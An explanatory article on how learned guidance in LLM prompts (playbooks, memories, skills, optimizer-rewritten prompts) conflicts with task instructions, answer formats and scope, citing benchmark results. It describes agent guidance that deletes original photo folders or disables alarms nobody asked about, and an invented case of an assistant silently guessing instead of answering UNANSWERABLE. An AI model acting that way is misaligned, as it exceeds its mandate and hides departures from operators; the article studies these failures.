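# How LLM systems keep learned guidance subordinate to the task prompt, answer format and scope

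## What is learned guidance, and what should it be subordinate to?

Learned guidance is text that a system writes, distills or tunes from earlier work and inserts into later prompts. It includes lessons, skills, memories and tuned instructions. A large language model (LLM) does not learn from use, because training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After training, it starts every job with only the text in its prompt. Developers who want an assistant to improve with experience therefore often change that text instead of the weights. After a job, the system records what worked and what failed, and it adds some of that record to later prompts.

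The same prompt also holds the task prompt, which is the instructions for the current job. These come from the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions), the user, or a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The guidance and the task prompt usually agree, but sometimes a lesson that was right for earlier jobs is wrong for this one, even though no attacker has tampered with it.

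### How a prompt is put together

An agent, an LLM that works through a job in many steps and calls tools along the way, gets its prompt from many places. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, lists system instructions, user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory stores, policy rules and the output of other agents, among others. He uses the term "context assembly" for the process that decides at run time what goes in, in what order, with what priority and under what trust boundary. (He works partly for ProofAgent.ai, a vendor of agent evaluation, so he has an interest in the problem looking important. The list itself is uncontroversial.)

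*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete prompt from its system, ACE, which keeps a playbook, a list of lessons that an agent writes after tasks and reads before later ones. The prompt is for AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. The prompt opens with the assistant's role and the basic commands, followed by the playbook between begin and end markers. Three worked examples follow, then a list of key instructions, the user's name and contact details, and finally one line with the task. Retrieved material arrives during the task, in the results of the code the agent runs.

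Even when a prompt is laid out in separate sections, the model receives it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Developers submit messages under different roles. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* gives system, user and assistant as the conventional three, with a "developer" role added for OpenAI's GPT-OSS model. Software then converts the messages and their role labels into that single sequence. OpenAI, for example, documents a renderer that turns system and developer messages in its harmony format into tokens. Bousetouane, writing about malicious text, points out that trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same inference mechanism, so labels and delimiters lower the risk without creating a real boundary. They don't create a real boundary around a well-meant lesson either.

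A bit of notation shows what gets lost. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey, write an agent's choice of action as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ is what it retrieves from memory, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task specification, which stays fixed during the task. The formula has one slot for memory and another for the task. In a running system both are stretches of text in one sequence, and nothing in the mechanics stops $m_t$ from changing what $\mathcal{Q}$ amounts to. Training can teach a model to rank sources by their labels, but the format alone does not.

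The guidance can also add a lot to the input. In Zhang and colleagues' AppWorld runs, the average input per task, summed over all steps, rose from about 172,000 tokens without a playbook to about 366,000 with one, while the task itself was still one line at the bottom of the prompt.

### Where learned guidance comes from

ACE builds its playbook one lesson at a time, using three model calls. A Generator attempts the task. A Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any available feedback (error messages, unit-test results, sometimes a known correct solution) and extracts a lesson. A Curator compares the lesson with the current playbook and outputs only what is missing. Ordinary code then merges the new entry, so no model rewrites the older ones. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the system marked it helpful or harmful.

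The paper also describes a step that removes near-duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that ACE's current implementation only appends entries and does not prune them effectively. Its experimenters capped the playbook at 100 entries to keep the prompt manageable. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes ACE as never removing lessons. Since ACE includes the whole playbook in the prompt, each lesson added is then present for every later task.

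Dynamic Cheatsheet does the opposite and rewrites its memory as a whole. In the basic version by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, the loop has two steps:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator answers question $x_i$ with the cheatsheet $M_i$ in its prompt, and the curator then produces a new cheatsheet from the old one, the question and the answer $\tilde{y}_i$. The curator has no answer key, so it must judge the answer itself. The benefit is clearest in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four given numbers must combine to make 24. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination. The program went into the cheatsheet, and accuracy rose from 10% to 99% under a variant that also looks up similar past questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic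 by hand and went from 12% to 14%. Both models are old, but the mechanism is the same. Rewriting the cheatsheet can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues saw one shrink from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without memory.

ReasoningBank, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), stores many small lessons and retrieves only a few. After each task, a model labels the attempt a success or a failure, again without a reference answer, and extracts up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier task (only one by default) and adds its items to the system prompt, where an operator's instructions normally go. The items are surrounded by a wrapper, which is fixed text that tells the model how to treat inserted guidance. ReasoningBank's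 wrapper lets the agent use an item when it feels relevant, and asks it to discuss each item explicitly before acting.

A skill is a reusable instruction file for one kind of job, often with a worked example. The literature also uses the word more broadly, and the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) counts six senses, from program code to trained add-on weights. The form that matters most for prompts is the SKILL.md package, which contains instructions in plain Markdown and can include code or other resources. Agents increasingly write and revise these files themselves. Li divides this cycle into gathering evidence, proposing an edit, checking it, admitting it to the library, retrieving it and maintaining it. The field is young, with 103 of the 124 papers in the survey's audit set dating from 2026. One benchmark that Li discusses found that agents can use skills heavily but benefit little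 from them.

Hu and colleagues divide agent memory into three types. Factual memory holds knowledge from interactions with users and the environment, experiential memory holds what the agent learned about solving tasks, and working memory manages information within a single task. A system forms a memory by selecting information from an interaction, later merges it with other memories or resolves contradictions between them, and retrieves it when it seems relevant to the task. A remembered fact can work like an instruction. If the store contains "this user likes full explanations", the model may explain its answer even when the operator wanted only a number.

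The last kind of learned guidance has no separate slot in the prompt, because a prompt optimizer rewrites the instructions themselves. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), runs a candidate prompt on a small batch of training tasks, then gives another model call the prompt, the record of the run, the scores and any written feedback. That call proposes a new version. If the new version scores better on the batch, GEPA keeps it and measures it on a larger validation set. To avoid getting stuck, GEPA builds on prompts that do best on particular examples, not only on the overall leader. At the end it returns the prompt with the best average score. In one case, the seed prompt was a single line naming the input fields and the output field, while the optimized prompt was a long document with observations and lessons, examples and a list of things to avoid. The guidance and the task prompt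 are then one text, so the guidance can't be put under a separate label that ranks it below the task.

People use learned guidance because it often improves results. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4. With the stronger GPT-5.1, it raised the score on the easier of the two test splits from 54.2 to 65.8. The gain depends on good feedback. On a financial labelling test where ACE updated its playbook as it went, without access to correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3. Pham and colleagues report that the same procedure can produce a helpful playbook in one run and a harmful one in the next.

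### What guidance can displace

The argument for ranking learned guidance below the task is that whoever wrote the task prompt knew what they wanted from this job, while the guidance was drawn only from earlier jobs. ACE's Curator, for example, is told that its playbook will help with "similar questions", and it can't aim for anything more specific. So a lesson can be good evidence about how to get something done and still contain no information about what the operator wants this time.

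- The task prompt as a whole. Guidance displaces it when the assistant does a neighbouring job, perhaps a more familiar one, in place of the job at hand.
- The answer format, which is the required form of the output. Suzgun and colleagues had models put the final answer between two tags so that a program could extract it. A correct answer in the wrong place can be worth nothing to such a program.
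- The benchmark policy: the rules of an evaluation, such as which tools and data are allowed and when to decline to answer. AppWorld's key instructions include closing a task without an answer if the task asked for no information. Pham and colleagues found a self-written lesson to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". With such rules in the prompt, one model gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, against 37.5% without them.
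- The scope, meaning what the question asks for and what the assistant is permitted to do about it, and no more. An AppWorld prompt that GEPA wrote, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, includes advice to delete the original photo directories after compressing them, and to disable all other alarms when changing one. Presumably some training task wanted exactly that. For a user who only wants a folder compressed, the deletion is an action that nobody requested.

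The task prompt, answer format and scope overlap, since a format rule or a limit on scope is usually part of the task prompt. They are still worth distinguishing because they fail differently. A program can detect a malformed answer, but it won't detect that the photos are gone unless somebody thought to check for them.

Most guidance can be followed without giving up any task requirement. Let $T(x)$ be the set of outputs that meet every task requirement on input $x$, and $G(x)$ the set of outputs that follow the guidance. If the two sets don't overlap, there is a true conflict, and the assistant has to give something up. If they do overlap, the assistant can satisfy both by choosing an output that is in both sets, and the guidance fills a gap that the task left open. For example, one of the sample lessons in ACE's Reflector prompt is to keep requesting pages of results from an app until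 nothing comes back, instead of stopping after a fixed number. The operator had already required the agent to go through all the pages, so the lesson only adds how to do it.

Whether the sets overlap depends on $x$, so the same lesson can be harmless on a hundred inputs and conflict with the task on the next. Even when the sets overlap, a model can produce an output outside $T(x)$ because it follows the guidance in the most obvious way and misses the way that would also have satisfied the task.

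### An invented example

The following case is invented. An operator runs an assistant that answers questions about documents and passes the results to another program. The task prompt has three lines:

1. Answer the question from the supplied passage only.
2. Return only a JSON object of the form `{"answer": "..."}`, with the answer alone as its value.
3. If the passage does not settle the question, write UNANSWERABLE as the answer.

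JSON is a standard text format for data that programs can read. The system has also stored a note from earlier work, which it inserts above the question: "Always give a concrete answer and explain the reasoning." The note probably came from jobs where every question had an answer and readers liked to see how the assistant reached it.

The passage reads: "The bridge at Harlow Mill opened in 1931 and carried two lanes of traffic." The question is who designed the bridge. The only correct output is `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}`. Each half of the note collides with different lines:

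| Task line | "Always give a concrete answer" | "Explain the reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passage only (scope) | Broken: the passage names no designer, so the name has to come from somewhere else | Not broken: an explanation can keep to the passage |
| 2. JSON object only (answer format) | Not broken: a guessed name fits the form perfectly well | Broken: the explanation needs text outside the object, a second key, or room inside the answer |
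| 3. UNANSWERABLE (benchmark policy, if this is a test) | Broken: the note rules out the one permitted answer | Not broken: the assistant could decline and explain why |

The first half also overrides the task prompt as a whole. The operator wanted to know what the passage establishes, but the assistant now reports what is likely.

If the question instead asks when the bridge opened, the first half of the note is harmless, since "1931" is both concrete and correct. A developer who tested the note only on answerable questions would see no problem with that half. The second half still breaks line 2 on every question, unless the model can put its explanation in a separate reasoning channel that the receiving program never sees.

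An override may or may not be visible in the output. Suppose the assistant follows both halves and writes: "The passage names no designer, but county engineers usually designed bridges like this. `{"answer": "The county engineer"}`". The override of lines 1 and 3 is open, because the output shows that the answer goes beyond the passage. If the assistant follows only the first half, it returns `{"answer": "The county engineer"}`. The object is valid, the key is right and the answer is plausible. This is a silent override, a case in which guidance displaces a task requirement and the output doesn't disclose it. Only someone who goes back to the passage will find it. The broken format in the first output is also silent, since nothing in the text mentions that a note overrode line 2, but the receiving program will probably fail to parse it and someone will investigate. An operator who then fixes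 the format by stripping out everything around the JSON object turns the open override into the silent one.

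## How does learned guidance break a required answer format?

An AppWorld task ends when the agent calls `complete_task`, a function that takes an optional answer. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) states the benchmark's convention for this answer in a prompt for a model that grades attempts. A task that only asks for an action must end with no answer or with `None`. A task that asks for information needs only the exact value, so `10` passes and "The answer is 10 songs." fails.

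Pham and colleagues found a lesson in a self-written playbook to always pass a concrete, non-empty string, and to keep it short and factual, such as "Removed 5 songs". Following this lesson violates that convention on every action task. AppWorld's checker expects no answer on these tasks and fails any that include one, even if a human reader might like the message.

Qwen3.8-27B's rates of unwanted answers on these tasks, 69.0% with such rules and 37.5% without them, come from a randomized comparison, the basis of a method called Randomized Block Curation. Pham and colleagues sorted the playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and included each block at random in about half of the practice runs, so the figures are for a block of 14 lessons, not for the one sentence. Runs with the block succeeded 25.0% of the time and runs without it 53.9%. These are raw rates, and in runs without the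 block, the other seven were still included at random. One of those seven was also harmful and had rules of the same kind, so the model would probably have answered fewer than 37.5% of these tasks with no playbook.

The same family of rules also appeared with the other two models. Gemma-4-31B's worst block raised its rate of unwanted answers from 44.6% to 76.2%, and one block raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 66.8% to 78.7%.

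### Why a rule about the last step reaches every task

A rough formula for what a bad lesson costs per task is

$$\text{expected loss} = a \cdot c \cdot d$$

where $a$ is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches a step that the lesson covers, $c$ is the share of those in which the lesson conflicts with the task, and $d$ is the resulting drop in the chance of success. For a wrong lesson about playlists, $a$ is small. Every task ends with `complete_task`, so for a wrong lesson about that call $a$ is 1. Answer formats are mostly rules about the last step, which is why a mistake in one can outweigh a lot of good advice about the steps before it. On AppWorld with pass/fail feedback, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 with no playbook, and 31.2, 17.7 and 8.7 with the three playbooks that it wrote for itself.

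Because the lesson applied to every attempt, ACE's Reflector tagged it helpful 123 times and never harmful. The Reflector received only attempts made with the lesson in the prompt, so it could not compare them with attempts made without it. Its only feedback was whether the task had passed. When Pham and colleagues gave it the result of each unit test instead, it wrote no such rule. Their explanation is that a Reflector without access to the checker writes rules for an imagined one. Qwen3.5-9B was a partial exception. It tagged one of its harmful lessons as harmful 920 times and as helpful 271 times, but ACE never removes a lesson, so it stayed in the prompt.

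Retrieving lessons by similarity, so that each task gets only the relevant ones, works badly for format rules. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the USD symbol next to monetary amounts. That rule has no textual resemblance to a question about a company called Beta Inc., so a similarity search won't find it. The paper's system therefore sorts learned rules into format and content, and inserts the format rules before the agent starts, whatever the query. This is sensible if the rule is right, but if it is wrong, $a$ is 1 again. The paper also warns that a rule applied where it doesn't belong can leave an agent worse off than having no memory, and argues for inserting nothing by default when nothing needs to change.

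Retrieval can also deliver a bad rule to the wrong tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes an early version of its memory system on a set of GitLab tasks. One task asked for the user's repositories with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". The component that wrote lessons could see that answer, and it stored advice to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. Three related tasks then retrieved the lesson. Their correct answers named repositories, but the agent returned "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. The lesson was true as worded but included no procedure for checking whether its condition held. A later version stored instructions to sort the projects by stars and verify the counts, and the same three tasks succeeded every time. Between the two versions, the lesson writer had lost access to the correct answer and the system had stopped learning from lucky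 successes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

### Requirements that the score leaves out

In AppWorld, the wrong format lowered the score, but many prompts contain requirements that don't affect the score. A developer might ask for JSON, citations and short answers, then measure only whether the answers are correct. Han and Kim's preprint *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested what happens to such requirements when a program rewrites the prompt to raise the score. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses, measures, tests and stopping rules before the main runs, although in their own repository rather than an outside registry.

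They ran GEPA and two other optimizers. MIPROv2 proposes new instructions and uses small batches of trials to estimate which are likely to score well. TextGrad has a model criticize the output, then uses the criticism to revise the prompt. All three could change only the instructions, so they could not add worked examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the new prompts.

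There were three benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph, SQuAD 2.0 questions concern a single passage, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output. For the two question-answering tasks, the score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. The optimizers trained only on answerable questions. The test sets added unanswerable ones, which for HotpotQA meant 150 items from which Han and Kim had removed the supporting paragraphs. The initial prompt had one sentence for each requirement, and ordinary code checked the outputs:

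| Requirement | What the initial prompt asked for | What the code checked |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A single JSON object with exactly the keys shown, and nothing else | The whole output parses as JSON with those keys |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | Titles of the supporting paragraphs, taken from the context | Every title appears in the input, with at least one on answerable items |
| Abstention | UNANSWERABLE when the context is not enough | The answer is exactly that word on unanswerable items |
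| Length | An answer of at most 20 words | The word count |

This is close to the invented bridge example, with an optimizer in place of the stored note. For each requirement, Han and Kim compared the outputs of the old and new prompts item by item:

$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repairs}}{\text{all test items}}$$

A new violation is an item that met the requirement before and fails it afterwards, and a repair is the reverse. Running the initial prompt twice gave at most 0.7% new violations, so noise was small.

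On HotpotQA, the three optimizers raised exact match from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%. Valid citations appeared to fall sharply at the same time, with a net regression of 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. Answer length and abstention also got worse. On SQuAD 2.0, abstention improved slightly, and on IFEval the score barely changed. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimizers had caused regressions. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the optimizers improved accuracy but made citations worse.

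### Where the citations went

Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, length and abstention requirements rose and fell together across runs, and looked for a common cause. They did not preregister the later analysis.

Their scoring program searched the output for the first JSON object. If it found none, it counted every applicable content requirement as violated. Under the initial prompt that happened on 0.7% of the HotpotQA outputs, and under the optimized prompts on 29.5%. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were outputs with no object in them. The model had not cited the wrong paragraphs. It had started to reason in plain text, and it ran into the limit of 200 output tokens before it reached the JSON. All 1,629 unparseable outputs in the question-answering runs were exactly 200 tokens long. (The runs did not record why each output stopped, so the length is the evidence.)

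Han and Kim then ran the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Output limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Citation, net regression in points | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Citation, net regression in points | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
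| Correct abstentions on unanswerable items | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable items | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

All 4,500 responses now ended normally and contained a JSON object. Compared with the initial prompt, citations were slightly better and the other content requirements stayed within half a point. MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest. The abstention rows show how a token limit can distort this kind of measurement. Under MIPROv2's prompts, the model declined to answer as often as before, but at 200 tokens it appeared to have stopped because the limit cut off its responses before the part where it declined.

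The optimizers settled on these prompts even though the 200-token limit also applied during optimization. Running out of tokens before answering hurt the score on only that item, while reasoning first helped on many others. With MIPROv2's prompts, nearly half of the outputs contained no answer, but the score was still twice that of the initial prompt. Han and Kim connect this to a finding by Tam and colleagues (2024) that models reason markedly worse under format restrictions. Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately, so this explanation of the gain is plausible but unconfirmed.

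### The parser decides how bad it looks

The optimized prompts still broke the instruction to output a JSON object and nothing else. So did the initial prompt, on 90.4% of HotpotQA outputs, usually because the model put the object inside a code fence (the marker lines that set off code in Markdown). The optimizers replaced much of one violation with another. Whether the result got better or worse depends on the parser, the part of the receiving program that reads the output. From Han and Kim's figures one can work out how many responses four setups would reject:

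| What the parser accepts | Output limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a bare JSON object | 200 | 90.4% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 36.4% |
| An object with or without a code fence, and no other text | 1,024 | at least 2.7% | at least 38.9% | at least 62.2% | at least 25.7% |
| The first object anywhere in the output | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| The first object anywhere in the output | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

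The second row counts only responses that open with reasoning, so the true figures could be higher.

Optimization improved results with the strictest parser. With a parser that only strips code fences, a common arrangement, it made a working system fail on a quarter to nearly two thirds of requests. With the most tolerant parser, the damage depended on the output limit and disappeared at 1,024 tokens. Han and Kim computed their target score with the most tolerant parser, so the only one of these effects it could reflect was responses being cut off at the output limit. Developers who evaluate with a more tolerant parser than their deployed program uses will miss format failures in the same way. The optimized prompts also produced longer responses, which cost more and take more time. The 90th-percentile length rose from 85 tokens under the initial prompt to between 235 and 355 under the optimized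 ones.

### Two gates and what they cost

Han and Kim also tried two deliberately simple gates, which are tests that a prompt or an output must pass. Neither met the preregistered goal of removing at least half of the new violations while losing no more than one point of exact match.

After optimization, the selection gate tested the three best candidates from each run on the validation items plus 50 unanswerable ones. It accepted a candidate only if net regression was zero or less on every unscored requirement, and returned the initial prompt if none passed. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates, which eliminated the violations but also the entire gain, leaving exact match at 18.7%. On SQuAD 2.0 it accepted a candidate in five of nine runs, and average exact match was between 49.7% and 61.2%, compared with 72.0% to 78.0% without the gate.

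A zero-regression rule on a validation set of 150 to 200 items is very strict, because one flipped item is enough to reject a prompt. In three HotpotQA runs, the initial prompt failed the comparison with itself. The gate also ran under the 200-token limit, so most rejections probably came from truncated outputs, and the same candidates might have passed with a larger limit.

During optimization, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any output that violated a requirement and sent the optimizer a description of the violation. With GEPA, this raised the share of strictly valid JSON on HotpotQA from 19.2% to 73.7%, but exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, the valid share rose from 63.6% to 78.4%, and exact match fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. MIPROv2's starting prompt broke the format on nearly every item, so it scored close to zero under the gate. MIPROv2 still returned that prompt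 unchanged in all six of its gated question-answering runs, and Han and Kim did not find out why it adopted none of its candidates.

The in-loop gate lowered accuracy even at the looser limit of 1,024 tokens. GEPA's prompts reached 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it, and TextGrad's reached 42.8% and 54.9%. The gated prompts produced a reasoning preamble less often, which fits the idea that the accuracy came from the preamble. If so, an operator who needs bare JSON could get both the format and the accuracy by giving the model a separate place to reason, though the experiments with the two gates did not test this.

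The evidence behind these numbers is limited. The study used one small task model from one provider, and Han and Kim did not carry out a planned replication with an open-weight model. Each optimizer had three runs per task, with at most 500 calls to the task model, well below the budgets in the optimizers' original papers. The study could have missed net regressions of less than about 15 points. Only HotpotQA produced large regressions, and the 200-token limit was not chosen to study truncation. The claim that truncation explains these regressions is better supported than the rest, because the problem disappeared when the same prompts were run with a larger limit.

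### Rewriting the prompt and adding to it

A playbook adds a separate block to the task prompt, while an optimizer like GEPA rewrites the prompt itself. A rewrite can delete or weaken the operator's requirement, and the new text doesn't show which sentences came from the operator. The developer can compare the two versions, but can remove the guidance only by going back to the old prompt. A separate block leaves the operator's text intact, and the developer can measure its effect by removing it and rerunning the same tasks, as Pham and colleagues did.

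Han and Kim's results suggest that a separate block has a smaller advantage for the answer format than this reasoning implies, because optimization rarely deleted the requirements. They searched each optimized prompt for the key phrase of each requirement and found it in 61 of 63 cases. In 27 of those 61, compliance with the requirement still got worse. The prompt usually still contained the sentence requiring only a JSON object when the model wrote paragraphs of reasoning before the object. The search matched exact strings, so it could not detect whether another sentence had weakened or contradicted the phrase. A developer who only checked that the required sentences were present would have approved nearly all of these prompts.

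The behaviour changed even though the wording of the requirement stayed the same. This matters for playbooks because a separate block guarantees only that the wording is kept. Advice elsewhere in the prompt can still conflict with the requirement, even if it isn't a rule about format. "Work through the evidence first" is enough to create a conflict, and so is a worked example in a skill file whose output has a different format.

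Learned guidance can also break the required format when the format line is part of the editable text. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), small open models revised their own playbooks after seeing one randomly chosen failure. When the playbook had no faults, the revisions lowered the overall score, mostly because they rewrote the line that controls the length and format of responses. Revision raised the score when the experiment planted bad rules that caused many failures at once. A single failure is weak evidence against a format line that serves every task, because it doesn't show how many successes depend on that line. Keeping the line outside the editable text would prevent these rewrites.

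### Which format requirements hold

Some format requirements survive pressure from the rest of the prompt better than others. The most direct evidence comes from long coding sessions, not from learned lessons. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took snapshots of real sessions, added an unrelated request at the end and compared the response with one that followed meaningless filler of the same length. At a late point in one session, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four requests of different strictness:

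| Required output | Length compared with the filler condition | Effect of the session |
|---|---|---|
| One word, yes or no | 1.0 times | None |
| A fixed JSON object, `{"status":"ok"}` | 1.0 times | None |
| One bash command, with no preamble or Markdown | 13.8 times | Much longer output |
| One sentence | 0.8 times | The content moved to the session's topic |

Models still followed the requests that fixed every character but not the two that described the output more loosely. Ding and colleagues conclude that drift breaks soft format constraints but not byte-exact ones. Most outright violations of the bash requirement came from four Anthropic models. Several models from other companies followed the instruction literally but wrote far longer responses than they did after filler. Newer models often passed strict-format tests nearly every time.

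A second experiment by the same group complicates the rule. After real sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had to produce CSV tables, short YAML files, transformed word lists and JSON objects in an exact structure. It passed all 900 trials in a first attempt, which used different prompts that emphasized the format three times. With harder prompts that stated the format once, it passed 82.1% of trials overall and 60.8% for YAML. Almost every failure was correct content inside a code fence. The experimenters had kept only formats that the model sometimes failed in a pilot, so 82.1% is not a typical rate. They also didn't test the model without a session, so it's unclear how much the session contributed to the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a fence around 370 of 450 HotpotQA outputs under Han and Kim's initial prompt, without any prior session. Recent context does have some effect, because a short exchange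 that demonstrated strict formatting raised Sonnet 5's pass rate by 7 to 8 points, whether or not it also reminded the model that it was an AI assistant.

The code fence looks like a habit, and models generally have more trouble following formats that oppose their habits. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded how a model formats an answer when nobody specifies a format, then gave it requirements that either matched or opposed that format. Qwen3.6-27B met 91.3% of the matching requirements and 86.8% of the opposing ones. When it had to meet three requirements in one response, the rates fell to 87.3% and 84.1%. These were single prompts with no learned guidance, but the drop with three requirements suggests that a lesson can reduce compliance just by adding another requirement, even if it conflicts with nothing. A lesson that reinforces a habit, such as explaining the answer,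 probably reduces compliance more when the format forbids that habit.

Exact wording gives less protection when a lesson contradicts the requirement. Session history influences the model only in a general way, whereas the lesson about `complete_task` specified what to put in one field. AppWorld's convention for that field is exact, since an action task must have no answer there, yet Qwen3.8-27B still filled it in on most of those tasks. An output validator, a program that checks the form of a response, would catch a code fence or a paragraph of reasoning. But because the field accepts any string, the validator would let "Removed 5 songs" through unless it also checked whether the task had asked for information.

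## How does learned guidance change the question or loosen the rules?

An output can have the right format and still answer the wrong question. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this problem with GEPA, the optimizer that rewrites the instructions. Their benchmark gives an agent records, such as flight segments on expense claims, and rules about which records count. In the practice task, the agent writes a program that returns the largest department total. The test task has the same records and rules, but the correct answer is the sum of all the department totals.

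GEPA's new prompt included the practice question along with the rules. Of the 160 test programs written under such prompts, 137 returned the largest total, as the practice question asked, instead of the sum that the test task asked for. Accuracy averaged 6.8% in the runs that learned from feedback alone, while an agent with no learned guidance scored 47.8%. Both questions call for a whole number, so a format check would have accepted either answer.

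The experimenters then added a note to the step in which GEPA reflects on its mistakes, asking for a policy about which records count and leaving the form of the result to each task's own instructions. Accuracy rose to 49.5%. What GEPA had learned about the rules therefore raised accuracy by about two points, while what it had wrongly kept from the practice task had lowered it by about forty. Every practice task had asked for the largest total, so the feedback couldn't show that this requirement was specific to the practice tasks.

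### Rules that spread to the wrong items

The same benchmark measures whether a learned rule stays within its limits. Under one rule, the program must not count flight segments in "review queue B8", and the only example given is Lufthansa. B8 stands for the founding airlines of Star Alliance, which the task never mentions. Feedback during practice shows that Thai Airways belongs to B8 and ITA Airways does not. The test then includes airlines that never came up in practice. The program should exclude some, such as United, and keep counting others that only look similar. The benchmark has 20 such series, each with four levels. Each level adds a rule, and the earlier rules stay in force.

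As rules accumulated, the programs wrongly applied the first rule to more items outside its category. With Dynamic Cheatsheet and the model GPT-6-Sol, they correctly kept 99.4% of items outside that category at level 1 but only 77.5% at level 4. With ACE and the weaker GPT-6-Luna, the share fell from 95.0% to 84.4%. Each level has 160 such items, so the number wrongly excluded rose from 1 to 36 in the first case and from 8 to 25 in the second. The share of the category's unseen members that the programs recognized changed by no more than three points.

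Each condition ran only once per series, and a level 4 program has to implement four rules at once. Some of the added errors may therefore come from writing a longer program and not from the stored text. The figures for the whole test also show that learned guidance doesn't always broaden a rule:

| Model | Learned guidance | Items outside the category that were kept | Unseen members that were excluded | Accuracy |
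|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | None | 94% | 1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | ACE | 92% | 12% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Dynamic Cheatsheet | 95% | 12% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | ReasoningBank | 51% | 9% | 33.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | None | 39% | 6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | ACE | 95% | 68% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Dynamic Cheatsheet | 90% | 76% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | ReasoningBank | 21% | 7% | 24.8% |

Without guidance, GPT-6-Sol guessed at categories such as airlines based in European countries, and excluded far too much. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet largely corrected this, but ReasoningBank made it worse with both models. One of the general strategies it retrieved was to "infer the full category behind a field-note example", which is reasonable advice but doesn't specify where a category ends. The agent then excluded items because their descriptions seemed to fit.

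With GPT-6-Luna, the opposite mistake, making a rule too narrow, was more common. ACE's playbook listed the airlines that feedback had confirmed and included an instruction to match names exactly, so the program missed United. A list of confirmed names was enough to pass the practice levels, so practice didn't expose the mistake. ACE passed 95% of those levels but solved only 8% of the test inputs that required a rule to cover unseen members of a category.

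When the experimenters gave ACE a hint that each label stands for a well-known group, its playbook recorded that "B8 is Star Alliance". This rule matches many more of the right airlines, but because it omits the word "founding", it also covers airlines that joined the alliance later.

### Old fixes in new code

Programming agents can carry a fix from one job into another where it doesn't belong. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through earlier tasks from a real code repository, in order, while a memory system recorded notes. The agent then attempted a later task from the same repository with access to those notes. They tested Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash with each of five memory systems. The earlier tasks were either all related, a mix of related and unrelated, or a longer stretch of the repository's development.

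They measured both the help and the damage. Let $k_i$ be the number of successes on task $i$ in three runs without memory, and $m_i$ the number in three runs with it. Across $N$ tasks,

$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i}(3-k_i)\,m_i, \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i}k_i\,(3-m_i)$$

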